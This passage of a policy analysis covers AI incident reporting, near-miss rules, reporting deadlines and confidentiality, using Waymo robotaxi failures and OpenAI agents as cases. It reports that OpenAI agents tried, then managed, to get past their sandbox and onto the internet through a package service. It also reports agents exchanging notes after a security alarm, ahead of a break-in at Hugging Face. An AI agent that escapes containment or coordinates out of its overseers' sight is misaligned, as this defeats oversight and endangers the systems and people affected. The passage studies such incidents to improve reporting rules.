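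The Observatory counted over 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an automatically generated summary. Profile puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,600. These numbers depend on how many people use AI agents, how many users notice something odd, and how many of those post about it. If use had grown by 40% in a month and users had become 40% more likely to post, the count would have risen by 96% with no change in the agents' behaviour. News of the Hugging Face break-in came out in July and could easily have made people more likely to post.

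The growth may still be real, but the Observatory would need a denominator to show it. A company could supply one by having reviewers check a random sample of sessions each month, including those nobody complained about. The Observatory wants governments to require AI companies to monitor systematically for loss of control and to report cases publicly.

### How much warning there was

Counting the days between an early sign and the later event shows how much time a report could have bought.

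| Early sign | Later event | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2025: emergency hotline calls get no effective response from Waymo | 20 December 2025: San Francisco blackout | 195 |
| 18 May 2026: seven Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes | 11 November 2026: California's freeway ban | 177 |
| 8 May 2026: an OpenAI agent tries to get online | 11 July 2026: break-in at Hugging Face begins | 64 |
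| 27 June 2026: a security alarm leads to agents exchanging notes | 11 July 2026: break-in at Hugging Face begins | 14 |

In the first three cases, even a 15-day deadline would have left weeks or months to act. The length of the deadline would have mattered only after the alarm of 27 June. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, a day after the break-in began, and a 72-hour deadline on 30 June. Whether the event counted as reportable at all mattered more here than the length of the deadline, which legislators have given a lot of attention.

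These figures are generous, because they start from signs that look important only in hindsight. The hotline calls showed that Waymo's hotline might fail in an emergency, but they didn't predict a power cut. The blackout just happened to be the next big emergency. Nobody knows how many equally worrying signs were never followed by a serious problem. The freeway figure also ends with a regulator's decision rather than an injury.

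The freeway case also shows that reporting a problem does not guarantee that it gets fixed. Waymo filed a recall 30 days after the May incidents, so NHTSA had an account of the problem 147 days before California's ban. Waymo also changed its software, but there was no evidence that the fix worked, and its cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

### What a rule based on novelty would have caught

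A law could require a report the first time a system does something that its safety plan ruled out or did not consider, even if nobody is hurt. It could also require one any time a safeguard fails when someone needs it, again even if nobody is hurt.

Waymo would have had to report the hotline calls of June 2025 as a failed safeguard. The dispatchers already knew about the calls, but a report could have added details they could not see, such as how many people were answering. The May freeway incidents would also have counted, because cars entered closed lanes despite the restrictions and improvements Waymo had introduced in April. OpenAI's agents succeeded in getting online on 26 May, so OpenAI could not have argued that the sandbox had worked, as it might have after an agent's failed attempt on 8 May.

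Such a rule depends on somebody noticing a problem, so it would do little about pricing algorithms that quietly keep prices high or a sepsis model that misses patients.

A near-miss reporting rule would fail if software decided what was novel, because detectors of unfamiliar scenes would raise far more false alarms than any regulator could review. Even a rule limited to visible trouble could produce too many reports. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the blackout. At half an hour of paperwork each, reporting that one day's stops would have taken about 800 hours, or 4% of NHTSA's annual estimate for the whole industry.

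Companies could report each new kind of event once and then just count repeats, which would take much less work than reporting every event. If they sent 1,000 such reports a year and each took four hours to assess, two full-time analysts could handle them, even if only 20 turned out to matter. But each company would then decide what counts as new, and would have an incentive to classify a strange event as a familiar one. Auditors could check a random sample of the events a company had not reported. If they examined 300 and found none that it should have reported, then probably less than 1% of its unreported events were wrongly left out.

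### Which details companies could keep secret

Companies will also object to revealing commercial data. NHTSA lets them claim confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. Outsiders would need these parts most when judging whether a failure was new and whether other cars with the same software could repeat it.

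San Francisco has had the same problem. Waymo claimed confidentiality for its detailed data on the blackout, so the city could not see where each stop happened or how long it lasted. SFMTA asked the state to reject such claims for stops on public roads. The request seems reasonable, since anyone on the pavement could have timed the same stops. Waymo has a better case for keeping its source code secret, and emergency planners don't need the code.

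In aviation, people give a full account of a near miss to an independent body, which publishes it without names. Anonymity works less well for AI, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few large robotaxi fleets and leading AI laboratories. Most readers could guess which company had a driverless car on a San Francisco freeway. Protection from punishment is also harder to justify for a company than for a mechanic who admits to a mistake. A law could instead protect the employees who report near misses and leave the company liable. SB 53 protects some staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

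Some delay in publication is justified when a report describes a weakness that others could still exploit. For example, an account of how agents reached the internet through a package service might help an attacker until the company closes the route. The regulator and any affected company could receive the report immediately, and the public could receive it after the repair.
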